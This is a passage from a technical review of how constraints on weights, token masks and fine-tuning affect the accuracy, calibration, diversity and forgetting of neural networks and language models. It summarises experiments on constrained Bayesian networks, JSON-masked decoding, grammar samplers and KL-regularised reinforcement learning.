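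Overconfidence is the greater worry. If a prediction adds up contributions from many weights, truncating the weights shrinks its spread by the same proportion as theirs on every input, even those far from any danger. The last column assumes that the intervals were calibrated before truncation and that all the uncertainty comes from the weights. Truncating at 2σ reduces coverage only slightly, but at 0.5σ an interval labeled 95% contains the true value less than half the time. Lechner and colleagues report neither the controllers' reward nor their calibration after truncation, so their experiments do not test this prediction.

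*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* measures the probability of a safe set of weights instead of rejecting weights outside it. Deciding whether even a single network is safe is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the paper computes a lower bound on this probability. Its algorithm samples weight settings, builds a box around each, and passes ranges of inputs and weights through the network layer by layer to check whether every possible output is allowed. If the boxes that pass do not overlap, the sum of their probabilities is the lower bound. This takes a few minutes for networks with millions of weights. The bound also limits side effects. If the certified boxes hold 90% of the probability, truncating to them cannot change the probability of any yes-or-no behavior by more than ten percentage points.

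### Experiments with constrained Bayesian networks

Excluding unsafe weights exactly is difficult to combine with training. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020) warn in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks* that cutting off the weight distribution sharply makes the usual gradient-based methods numerically unstable. Most experiments therefore make the safe set more probable without completely ruling out everything outside it.

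That paper and its predecessor, *Output-Constrained Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yang, Lorch and colleagues, 2019), multiply the prior probability of each weight setting by a factor that shrinks when the network breaks the rule on sampled inputs. *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) limits the average violation instead. For hard constraints, it keeps raising the penalty on each broken rule during training until the average violation reaches zero. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona, 2026) adjusts each network's predictions to satisfy known equations, within a tolerance that the model learns from the data. The equations affect the weights only indirectly, through training.

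The table compares ordinary Bayesian networks with constrained ones. Except for accuracy, lower numbers are better for predictions and violations.

| Experiment | Rule | Prediction | Violations | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2019: treating low blood pressure | informative | accuracy 64.7% → 64.9% | 11.7% → 3.9% | not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, 2019: shoulder angles | informative | error 7.3 → 12.1 | 18.4% → 0.0% | log-likelihood 101 → −684 |
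| Yang and colleagues, 2020: intensive care | informative | accuracy 73.8% → 70.6% | 78.3% → 13.6% | not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, 2020: criminal risk scores | conflicts with the labels | accuracy 83.7% → 70.8% | gap between groups 24.7 → 2.9 points | not reported |
| Huang and colleagues: simulated curve | informative | squared error 0.232 → 0.005 | 77 → 0 of 200 points | spread 0.059 → 0.040 |
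| Huang and colleagues: aircraft landings | informative | squared error 0.00030 → 0.00029 | 675 → 454 | spread 0.0050 → 0.0036 |
| Marsh and colleagues: battery | informative | squared error 0.000113 → 0.000111 | 175 → 0.0009 | interval width 0.067 → 0.059 |

Rules helped most where they supplied information the data lacked. Huang and colleagues trained a network on points from only part of a curve and tested it on a wider range. Their rules required the network's output to stay between two limits and never fall, as was true of the actual curve. Accuracy and calibration both improved, with the typical error falling from about eight times the network's own estimate of its uncertainty to less than twice that estimate. A rule describing how overheating reduces output also lowered the error in a test on a solar power plant.

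When the data already covered the region that the rule described, the rule made little difference. The blood pressure task in the 2019 study required treatment whenever pressure fell below a threshold. The threefold drop in violations occurred when the researchers removed all such patients from the training data. When they kept those patients, violations fell only from 13.2% to 12.6%. (The headings in their results table appear to be swapped, so these figures follow their written account.)

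The clearest warning comes from the shoulder experiment, which restricted predicted joint angles to the range observed across all the recorded movements. The constrained network almost never left that range, but its test error rose by two thirds and its log-likelihood, a measure of how well the forecasts fit the data, fell sharply. Yang and colleagues still describe the predictive performance as "similar". They had added noise to the test data, which may have pushed some true angles outside the limits, but that cannot explain the results on the training data. On that data, the ordinary network put only 0.046% of its probability outside the limits, so filtering its outputs would have changed almost nothing. Yet the log-likelihood fell from 1,718 for the ordinary network to 1,343 for the constrained one. The constraint may have changed predictions that already obeyed it, or the difference may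 have come from the approximate training method. One reported comparison with only 243 training examples is not enough to tell which.

A similar shift may have occurred in the 2020 intensive care task. The researchers chose rules for regions where they had little data, yet test accuracy fell by three percentage points, too much to be sampling noise with 69,000 test examples. Predictions probably changed for some patients outside the rules' scope, although the study does not report those patients separately. However, the F1 score, which rewards finding patients who need treatment without too many false alarms, rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

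None of these experiments tests a prohibitive rule. The closest is the criminal risk task. Its training labels came from COMPAS, a commercial system that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and that an investigation had found to be biased against African American defendants. The constraint tied predictions to each defendant's actual record instead. Accuracy fell because the researchers measured it against the biased labels, so the loss does not show that the predictions became worse. The constraint narrowed the gap between African American and other defendants mainly by raising the ratings of the other defendants. The share of them rated high-risk rose from 10.8% to 30.6%, while the share among African American defendants fell only from 35.5% to 33.5%. A rule that requires only similar treatment can be satisfied by treating more people harshly. When the researchers removed race from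 the inputs, the constraint instead narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the ratings of African American defendants, so the outcome depended on the details of the data.

### Narrower intervals without better predictions

Constraints usually made the networks more confident, whether or not accuracy improved. In the landing experiment, Huang and colleagues predicted the last 15 seconds of flights into Atlanta. For the aircraft's heading, the constraints reduced the network's predicted spread by 23%, while the squared error rose by 0.4%. The spread had already been far smaller than the typical error, so the network became more overconfident. The overall score for the probability forecasts still improved, from 0.018 to 0.011 (lower is better), because forecasts of other quantities, such as speed and altitude, got much better.

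Marsh and colleagues' battery model, whose two equations for voltage and heat are physical laws, struck a better balance between coverage and interval width. The predicted intervals contained 99% of the true values both with and without the constraint, but the constrained intervals were 12% narrower at nearly the same error. If these were meant to be 95% intervals, both sets were slightly too wide, and the constraint removed some of the excess.

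The formula behind this result would narrow the intervals even if the equations were wrong. Suppose a network predicts two independent quantities, each with variance 1, and a rule fixes their sum. Conditioning on the rule cuts each variance to 0.5 whatever value the rule sets, so a false value would give equally narrow intervals around the wrong predictions. The learned tolerance guards against this by letting the model relax an equation that conflicts with the data. It also makes the constraint soft. The battery model enforced the voltage equation tightly but left considerable slack in the heat equation.

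Combining a soft constraint with rejection can make a hard constraint practical. In a small example from 2020, Yang and colleagues sampled networks with and without the constraint built into the prior, then rejected every network that broke the rule. They rejected all 100 ordinary networks but only 4% of the constrained ones. Fine-tuning followed by a filter works the same way, with fine-tuning making violations rarer and the filter rejecting those that remain.

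### From small networks to language models

The covariance identity holds for a network of any size. A developer who trains several candidate language models and releases the first to pass a safety test is conditioning on safe weights, even though an ordinary language model has no weight distribution to truncate. If the candidates that pass also tend to refuse more harmless requests, released models will refuse more of these requests on average, even if no training step rewarded those refusals. Measuring how strong that tendency is requires comparing many candidates, because the identity does not predict it.

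Certification is much harder to transfer to language models. Lechner and colleagues' largest controller has 115 weights, including constant terms. A box that holds half the probability must extend 2.7σ from each weight's average for 100 independent weights, 5σ for a million, and 6.5σ for eight billion, the size of a small language model. The radius grows slowly, but it always exceeds the 2σ that the method certified for tiny networks, and a proof must cover every combination of weights inside the box. The certified rules also concern numbers, such as the angle of a pendulum, while no comparable formula defines which texts would help someone make a poison.

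Side effects may also spread further in language models than in these constrained networks. In one-dimensional examples, Yang and colleagues found that a constraint changed the network's uncertainty near the restricted inputs and left it almost untouched elsewhere. But the hidden units in their networks respond strongly only when their combined input is close to a particular value, which helps to keep changes local. A restriction on a language model's weights has more ways to affect unrelated prompts because the model's representations are shared. On the other hand, Yang and colleagues warn that constraints can interact unpredictably with the limits of a small network, and a larger model might have enough spare capacity to obey the rule without giving up anything else.

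## Decoding experiments: formats and grammars

Software that reads a language model's output usually needs it in a fixed format. A common one is JSON, which puts information into named fields between braces, as in {"answer": "Paris"}. Developers often enforce such formats by token masking, and most experiments on how masking affects a model's abilities involve this use.

Formats make good test cases because their rules are precise enough for a program to check whether an output obeys them. They also rarely forbid a correct answer, since a JSON field can hold almost anything the model could have written in prose. If accuracy drops, the cause must therefore be the enforcement or the unfamiliar format.

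Safety rules concern content, which no parser can judge, and they sometimes forbid correct answers. They also apply unevenly across prompts. A format constrains every output from the first token, so the safe mass (the probability the model gives to allowed outputs) is often tiny, whereas a safety rule leaves it close to one on ordinary prompts. Format experiments therefore probably overstate how much a safety mask degrades outputs on those prompts. They also can't show what a model will write in place of harmful content.

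### Eleven models with and without JSON

*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) compared free text with masked JSON in 11 open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Five were pretrained models (called base models in the paper), which have only learned to predict text. The other six were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow requests. The table shows each group's average scores in percent.

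| Test | Pretrained, free → JSON | Models that gained | Instruction-tuned, free → JSON | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 66.1 → 56.1 | 2 of 5 | 70.7 → 62.4 | 0 of 6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 22.1 → 28.0 | 2 of 5 | 55.6 → 38.1 | 0 of 6 |
| True facts in biographies (FActScore) | 38.2 → 39.2 | 3 of 5 | 30.1 → 35.7 | 5 of 6 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 39.6 → 39.7 | 2 of 5 | 52.8 → 47.2 | 0 of 6 |
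| Multiple choice (TruthfulQA) | 22.9 → 22.7 | 3 of 5 | 39.9 → 38.9 | 2 of 6 |

Schall and de Melo's results only partly support their conclusion that pretrained models often benefit from the constraint, while instruction-tuned models often do worse on tasks that require writing and about as well on multiple choice. Every instruction-tuned model did worse on reading comprehension and on following instructions. But only two of the five pretrained models improved on either test, and the pretrained models' reading comprehension scores fell more on average than those of the instruction-tuned models.

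The instruction-following test may exaggerate the loss. Some of its instructions restrict punctuation or layout, and a JSON wrapper can break those by itself.

Most of the tuned models scored higher on biographies when they wrote them in JSON. The score is the share of stated facts that are true, and JSON biographies were usually much shorter. The tuned Llama model's score rose from 36% to 47%, but it stated about 45 facts instead of 103, so the number of true facts fell from roughly 37 to 21.

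Schall and de Melo did not use masking in the multiple-choice tests, so those results provide little evidence about its effects. They placed the opening of a JSON answer before each option and compared the options' probabilities. Even without masking, two of the tuned models lost 12 and 13 points on MMLU.

A mask can do far more damage when the prompt doesn't explain it, at least in pretrained models. For the reading comprehension scores in the table, Schall and de Melo had picked a suitable prompt for each model and decoding method. When they kept the free-text prompt and switched the mask on, the pretrained Mistral model scored 4.6% instead of 71.5%. The tuned Llama model lost only about one point, and the tuned Phi-3 model improved by seven. Masked models also gained more from additional worked examples in the prompt.

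To explain the losses, Schall and de Melo took the questions that a model answered correctly in free text but wrongly in JSON, and compared the probability it gave the first token of each answer. They report lower probabilities in JSON and conclude that the mask forces models away from the phrasing they would otherwise use. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only questions on which the JSON answer was wrong, and models tend to give wrong answers lower probabilities. A fair test would add the questions that the model answered correctly in JSON but wrongly in free text. The mask also removes very little at the token they measured, since the format allows almost any text after the opening quotation mark. The lower probabilities probably come from the unusual context that the forced brace and field name create.

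### Writing freely first

If the context is the problem, changing it should help. In *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) have the model write a free-text draft, then add the draft to the prompt and generate the final output under the mask. The mask allows the same tokens as before, but the model now assigns them higher probability.

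They measure cumulative distortion with the projection tax, which is the sum of −log(allowed mass) over the steps of a masked output, averaged across outputs. In their example, the allowed mass stays below 0.53 at every step and is close to zero for the first tokens, because the model gives most of its probability to tokens that begin a sentence, while the grammar requires a brace.

One weakness of the measure as an explanation of lost accuracy is that it includes distortion that no method of enforcement can avoid. If every valid output starts with a brace and the model gives the brace a probability of 0.01, that step alone adds 4.6 nats. The filtered distribution has the same 4.6 nats of distortion, and the step doesn't change the odds among valid answers. Reddy and colleagues also prove that average accuracy can change by at most the square root of half the distortion. This limit reaches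 100 percentage points at 2 nats, so the 4.6 nats from the brace are enough to make it uninformative.

The experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. An output counted as a success only if it was both correct and valid. The table gives averages over the six models, in percent.

| Task | Room to reason inside the format | Format requested, no mask | Mask | Draft, then mask |
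|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | yes, a "steps" field | 54.7 | 64.5 | 77.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | yes, a "steps" field | 27.6 | 29.0 | 41.9 |
| Symbolic arithmetic (GSM-Symbolic) | no, one expression only | 21.3 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| Logic puzzles (FOLIO) | only as logical formulas | 0.2 | 19.5 | 24.3 |

Masking mostly worked better than only asking for the format, because it prevented invalid outputs. The exception was symbolic arithmetic, where the model must produce an expression immediately. The largest model could usually follow the format without masking, and masking also lowered its score on school arithmetic, from 91.1% to 86.4%.

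Drafting then added about 13 points on each of the three mathematics tasks. Relative to the masked score, the gain was 73% for symbolic arithmetic, and 21% and 44% for the two tasks whose format already has a "steps" field. Lack of room to reason explains part of the loss, but if it explained all of it, the gains on those two tasks should be much smaller. Reasoning inside JSON also seems to be worse than reasoning in prose. In one MATH500 problem, the masked model reduced a double sum correctly, then garbled the result a few steps later, even though the "steps" field would have accepted the correct line.

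A "thinking" field did even worse in Schall and de Melo's reading comprehension test, where it lowered all 11 models' scores. But they had capped answers on that test at 64 tokens, and if the cap still applied, the explanation may have left no room for the answer.

Drafting uses more computation, but extra attempts don't account for its whole gain. In Reddy and colleagues' tests on school arithmetic, a single draft followed by a single masked answer reached 78% accuracy, while a majority vote over 13 masked answers reached 73%. Some of the gain may come from the second pass correcting mistakes in the draft. Reddy and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the free drafts alone, so readers can't calculate what share of the accuracy lost to the constraint the method recovers.

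### Samplers that aim at the filtered distribution

Drafting changes the base model's probabilities and therefore the filtered distribution. Other methods keep the prompt unchanged and account for the completion probability, which masking leaves out.

Park and colleagues proposed the first of these in 2024 under the name grammar-aligned decoding. Their sampler records every dead end and lowers its estimate of the completion probability for the prefixes that led there. It converges to the filtered distribution in the limit, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues note that it can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. After 100 SQLite test files, it was farther from the target than plain masking.

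Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use a Markov chain instead. The sampler starts from a masked output, picks a point in it, and rewrites everything after that point with the mask still on. It then keeps either the old or the new version at random, with odds that depend on each version's probability under the base model and how likely masking is to produce it. Every version is valid, so the method avoids resampling. At a rate of 2 valid files in 500 attempts, resampling would need about 25,000 attempts to collect 100 files.

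Li and colleagues add backtracking, so the sampler may return to an earlier token and draw again when the mask removes a large share of the probability. In the PyTorch example, once the mask rules out matrix_rank, which no longer exists, the probability of the first token, "matrix", falls from 60% to 0.55%, and the sampler usually chooses the correct function.

Two methods from 2026 estimate the completion probability in advance. Özgü and colleagues collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and train a small classifier to predict, from the parser's current state and the candidate token, whether the finished output will be valid. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* trains a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of text, to imitate the language model, because completion probabilities are easy to compute exactly in the simpler model.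 The sampler then extends several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the others.

The table compares each method with plain masking.

| Method | Distance from the filtered distribution | Task result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar-aligned decoding | 0.35 nats, masking 0.16 | SQLite code reached by tests: 29.9%, masking 28.3% | 5.6 times the time |
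| Markov chain, 10 steps | measured divergence 2.1 to 5.1 times smaller | SQLite code reached by tests: up to 33.7%, masking 28.3% | ten rewrites per output |
| Backtracking | 1.5 nats closer | function names in real code: 49.3%, masking 35.6% | 20% to 60% more model calls |
| Parser-based correction | 0.04 nats, masking 0.16 | not measured | about the same time |
| Hidden Markov model, 8 particles | not reported | database queries: 69.1%, masking with 8 particles 67.2% | 2.9 to 9.5 times the time per token |

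The distances in different rows are not comparable. The figures in nats in the first and fourth rows come from Özgü and colleagues, who measured KL(filtered ‖ method) only over valid outputs that the base model produced in 1,000 attempts. This leaves out any probability that masking gives to outputs the base model would almost never write, such as matrix_power, so it probably understates masking's error. The Markov chain and backtracking studies measured KL in the opposite direction, with an unknown −log A added to every figure. Li and colleagues point out that such figures are meaningful only in comparison with others on the same problem.

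For one database grammar, the parser-based correction produced an output in three or four seconds, while grammar-aligned decoding took about 84 minutes. But plain masking stayed closer to the target than the correction did on one of four database queries, the one that had to combine several tables.

### Whether a more faithful distribution gives better answers

The largest gains come from a test that Li and colleagues built to expose masking's weakness. They asked models to call functions from an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The newer version still has these functions but puts a longer prefix before their names. Only the mask contained information about which version was installed. With the newer version, the Qwen2.5 Coder model named the right function 7% of the time in free text, 18% with masking and 55% with backtracking. At least one of 20 samples was right in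 61% of cases with masking, compared with 83% with backtracking.

Masking wastes much of the constraint's information because, as in the PyTorch example, it removes the wrong name only after the model has already written the wrong opening. On ordinary programming problems, where this happens less often, backtracking raised the share solved at the first attempt by only 0.6 to 5 percentage points over masking.

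The study of hidden Markov models allows a cleaner comparison because adding particles brings the sampler closer to the filtered distribution without changing the model or the rule. Starting from masking, accuracy on 500 database queries rose from 59.8% with one particle to 67.2% with eight. The version guided by the hidden Markov model rose from 56.2% to 69.1%. It did worse than masking with one particle, so a rough correction can reduce accuracy. On function calls, some of the guided version's advantage is unrelated to fidelity, because it finished every output while masking left almost 5% unfinished at the length limit.

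In other results, methods farther from the target sometimes performed better. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used their SQLite files to start a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running many mutated inputs, and measured how much of SQLite's code the inputs reached. After ten steps, all the Markov chain variants reached more code than masking, but the variants farthest from the target reached the most. Grammar-aligned decoding also reached more code than masking, although it was farther from the target.

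The way they estimated distance may explain this. When all 100 sampled files differ from one another, the estimate reduces to

estimated divergence = (average of −log base(y)) − log 100

A method can lower this number by generating files to which the base model assigns high probability, even if the files are very similar. The formula gives little credit for variety, which a fuzzer needs.

A faithful sampler can also be less accurate than plain masking. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on three constrained tasks, comparing masking, which always took the most probable allowed token, with two samplers that used ten particles each. On translating English into written sign-language glosses, masking scored 0.339 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the samplers scored 0.302 and 0.236. The order was reversed on finding names of people and places,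 where masking scored 0.434 and the samplers scored 0.511 and 0.578. The samplers used additional scoring terms, so their target was not exactly the filtered distribution.

Matching the base model's distribution over valid outputs more closely does not necessarily improve answers, because even a perfect sampler reproduces the base model's errors in ranking those outputs. Correcting the distortion from masking helps when the base model already ranks the right answer highest among valid outputs and masking has led to a different one.

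### Checkers that reject correct programs

The rules described so far have been accurate. Li and colleagues also used a type checker for the programming language TypeScript, which is supposed to block only programs that combine data in impossible ways. On one set of simple programming problems, StarCoder2 solved 56.7% in free text, 52.1% with the mask and 54.4% with backtracking. CodeLlama solved 48.7%, 45.9% and 47.7%, respectively.

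The checker must have caused these losses by rejecting valid code or failing to reach a decision in time. In this test the model always took its most probable token. If its unmasked program works, an accurate mask removes none of the program's tokens, so the masked model writes the same program. Li and colleagues also attribute the losses to the checker's limitations. Backtracking recovered about half of the loss in one model and almost two thirds in the other, but no sampler can restore programs that the rule excludes.

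This result bears more directly on safety than any other in the format literature. A faulty checker turns an informative constraint into one that forbids some correct answers, and safety classifiers make far more debatable judgments than type checkers. The result also shows that sampling exactly from the filtered distribution is not enough, because even a perfect sampler reproduces any errors in the safe set.

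### Training with the mask in place

The methods above have to be rerun every time someone uses the model. Tuccio and colleagues instead trained models with the mask switched on, so that the weights adapt to it. For each input, they randomly sample three masked outputs from the model and generate a fourth with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the most probable. A frozen copy of the original model scores all four, and training makes the better ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original.

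The scoring requires no correct answers to compare against. A *direct* reward measures how much probability the original model, without the mask, assigns to the output. Alone, this reward favors bland outputs that leave out information, so a *reverse* reward measures how well the original model could reconstruct the input from the output. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a scale from 0 to 1.

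| | Sign-language glosses | Topics of scientific abstracts | Names in news text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, masked | 0.611 | 0.478 | 0.752 |
| Original model, masked, beam search | 0.632 | 0.512 | 0.857 |
| Trained, direct reward only | 0.681 | 0.513 | 0.861 |
| Trained, reverse reward only | 0.744 | 0.622 | 0.597 |
| Trained, both rewards | 0.754 | 0.560 | 0.787 |

Training with both rewards outperformed ordinary masking on all three tasks and at all three model sizes, by an average of 9.8 points out of 100, and the trained model runs as fast as the original. Training without labeled data can therefore recover much of the performance that masking loses. The results were sensitive to the choice of reward. The reverse reward alone gave the best topic labels but the worst name recognition, well below the untrained model. Tuccio and colleagues trained each version only once, so some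 of these differences may be due to chance.

Training changed the relative probabilities of valid outputs, and the improvement also did not come from moving closer to the original filtered distribution. The training must be repeated whenever the grammar changes.

Tuccio and colleagues compared the trained models only with the grammar switched on. Training changes weights that all prompts share, so the models may have become better or worse at ordinary requests, but these experiments did not measure that. The other methods do not change the weights or affect unconstrained prompts. On constrained prompts, the researchers scored little beyond correctness and validity. Apart from the shorter biographies, their results provide almost no evidence on how a mask changes tone, caution or willingness to help.

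The models were also small by current standards. Li and colleagues tested the widest range, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Backtracking beat masking on function names at every size, so even the larger models in that range showed the distortion.

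## Fine-tuning experiments: diversity, forgetting and reasoning

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so it can alter answers that have nothing to do with the rule. Experimenters have measured three such side effects: answers become less varied, earlier skills weaken, and reasoning gets worse.

The filtered distribution would show almost none of this. It still covers every problem the base model can solve, and it changes the rate of any yes-or-no outcome by at most the fraction of the base model's answers that are unsafe. A ban on harmful content could therefore lower accuracy in mathematics by seven points only if at least 7% of the base model's answers to mathematics problems were harmful. Losses of that size must come from the way training enforces the rule.

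Most experiments that measure KL divergence reward models for correct answers rather than safe ones. A correctness rule rejects many outputs on nearly every training prompt, while a safety rule rejects almost nothing on ordinary prompts. The evidence below on diversity and forgetting comes from correctness training, and the evidence on reasoning comes from safety training.

### Fewer ways to prove a theorem

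Kruszewski and colleagues tested their family of divergences on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. They took about 10,000 solvable problems, kept 200 for testing, and gave each trained model 256 attempts at every test problem. They compared against GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

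| Training | One attempt (pass@1) | 256 attempts (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| Filtered target, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| Filtered target, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| Filtered target, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| Filtered target, α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 |
| Filtered target, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

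GRPO without a penalty gained almost 15 points on the first attempt, but it found proofs for only 162 of the 200 problems, 11 fewer than the base model. With about 16 or more attempts per problem, the base model did better. The GRPO model's proofs were also more alike. The entropy of the tactics (the commands that break a goal into simpler ones) fell from 2.81 to 1.64 nats, roughly equivalent to going from 17 equally common tactics to 5. On one problem the researchers examined, all 16 of the GRPO model's answers were identical.

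Changing α moves the model along this trade-off as the theory predicts. Near forward KL it keeps its coverage but gains less on the first attempt, and near reverse KL it behaves like GRPO. The size of the benefit is less certain. In 256 attempts, the model trained at α = 0.25 gained seven problems and lost three relative to the base model, a net gain of four that chance could easily produce. Coverage also drops by nine problems between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97, which suggests that results vary by several problems between training runs. The loss of 11 problems under plain GRPO is more convincing, because several other methods that maximize reward alone lost about as many. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 0.1 came within three problems and 1.3 points of the best low-α model, so a developer could get most of the protection without changing the divergence.

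The filtered distribution would solve on the first attempt every problem that the base model can solve at all, which is at least 86.5% of the test problems. None of these models came close, and the best reached 72.2%. Some of the shortfall is a failure to generalize, since the test problems were new. Kruszewski and colleagues don't determine whether the network is unable to represent a better solution or training fails to find one, and they suggest raising α gradually during training to find out.

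*The Choice of Divergence* reports a similar loss in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics and database queries. Models trained with a reverse-KL penalty, or with none, solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. On tasks unlike the training data, models trained with the reverse-KL penalty did worse than those trained without a penalty, which conflicts with the Lean result for a β of 0.1.

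In that study's remedy, a forward-KL penalty applies to training prompts that the base model almost always answers correctly. It trains the model to keep imitating a correct answer that the base model gave earlier. Harder prompts carry no penalty, so the model is free to change on them. This raised both pass@1 and pass@k above GRPO's. The study attributes the gain to the direction of the divergence, but its method also changes which prompts carry a penalty and adds regular training on earlier correct answers. Either of these could account for some of the gain.

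Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tested practice on old successes more directly. Their method, *replay*, stores the correct answers that a model finds during reinforcement learning and keeps training the model to imitate them. To see what replay protects, they split the improvement in pass@1 into two parts:

net improvement = attained gain − unrecovered loss

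The attained gain is the average rise, across problems, from the model's initial success rate to its highest rate so far. The unrecovered loss is the average fall from that peak to the current rate. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics, standard reinforcement learning gained 28.2 points and lost 17.5, for a net improvement of 10.7. With replay, the model gained only 22.1 points but lost 4.5, for a net improvement of 17.6. Its pass@64 was 75.5%, against 68.8% without replay.

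Replay raised pass@64 in all eight combinations of model and task that Shen and colleagues tried, and pass@1 in seven. In an extreme case, a number-puzzle task, the model in the standard run forgot how to solve many problems and stopped sampling correct answers to them. The training algorithm learns by comparing good answers with bad ones, so it could no longer learn from those problems, and pass@1 stalled at 31.8%. With replay, pass@1 reached 58.6%.

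### Forgetting skills outside the training task

Besides reducing variety on the trained task, fine-tuning can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of skills outside that task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates answers from an outside source. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with different settings, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They then tested each version on six unrelated benchmarks, including programming and common-sense reasoning. At the same level of skill on the new task, the supervised models had lost much more of their other skills. The reinforcement-learning models had kept almost all of their old scores, even though they were trained without a KL penalty.

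Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of training method. The best predictor was KL(base ‖ fine-tuned), measured only on prompts from the new task. They report its accuracy as R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains. The much-cited 0.96 comes from a toy experiment in which a three-layer image classifier learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Naming any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The researchers then measured how much the network forgot about recognizing clothes. For language models, the same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71.

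In the toy experiment, reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well (0.93), total variation distance did somewhat worse (0.80), and measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse (0.34 to 0.58). So, at least in a small network, the weights can change a lot without a large change in behavior.

For hard constraints, it matters a great deal which direction of KL better predicts forgetting. KL(base ‖ fine-tuned) grows without limit as the probability of forbidden outputs approaches zero. If the painkiller model keeps its allowed answers in the same proportions while training cuts its morphine recommendations from 1% to one in a million, this divergence rises from 0.43 to 2.26, while KL(fine-tuned ‖ base) rises only from 0.18 to 0.22. Removing the last rare violations would therefore do great harm to the model's other skills if forgetting depended on the first divergence, but almost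 none if it depended on the second. The toy results favor the first only slightly, too little to settle the question for safety rules.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For the two smallest models, they also measured KL(base ‖ fine-tuned), which had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting across 18 combinations of model, task and method. The squared correlation is 0.27, far below the earlier 0.71.

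The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line and pooled tasks on which KL differs greatly. Reinforcement learning on Countdown produced divergences of 35 and 71 with almost no forgetting, while one supervised run on general knowledge had a divergence of 3 but lowered scores on other tasks by 14 points. Their results for individual tasks are more informative. Reinforcement learning had both the lowest divergence and the least forgetting for each model on each task. Between the two kinds of supervised training, however, the run with the higher divergence led to less forgetting in four of six comparisons. KL divergence therefore distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised training, but it is a poor guide to which kind of supervised training causes less forgetting.

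The losses can extend to behavior that seems unrelated to the training task. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 41.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation. It won none after supervised training on Countdown puzzles, but 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. The study's main measure of forgetting also included two tests of resistance to harmful requests, so unrelated training can also erode safety.

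These results are surprising at first, because reinforcement learning minimizes the mode-seeking reverse KL, which might be expected to cause more forgetting than the mass-covering forward KL minimized in supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues explain them with a simulation in which bell curves stand for skills. If the model is a single curve, learning the new skill means moving that curve, and reverse KL causes slightly more forgetting (an overlap loss of 0.70, against 0.64 for forward KL). If the model already has two curves, reverse KL leaves the old skill almost untouched, while forward KL produces an overlap loss of 0.12. This second result matches the defense of reverse KL in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Language models have many skills, so the second case is probably the better analogy. However, reverse KL also caused forgetting in the simulation once the new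 target was far from both curves.

### What a KL penalty protects

The KL penalty that usually accompanies reinforcement learning does not seem to explain why it causes relatively little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty. Chen and colleagues compared a penalty weight (β) of 0.05 with a weight of 0 and found about the same balance between learning and forgetting, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions.

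Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that developers should measure the penalty on prompts from earlier tasks, where forgetting happens, rather than on prompts from the current task, as they do now. If a model's answers to the old prompts change little, its scores on the earlier tasks cannot change much. Luo and colleagues prove a limit of the same form as Reddy and colleagues' limit for masking, but with the distortion replaced by the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers to the old prompts. The limit is just as loose, but it shows which quantity a developer needs to control. A penalty on the current task controls that quantity only if the current and old prompts are similar.

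Luo and colleagues tested the argument on Qwen models that answer questions about images. They trained the models on five recent tasks, one after another: medical pictures, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Each task, just after learning it | All five tasks, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 |
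| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
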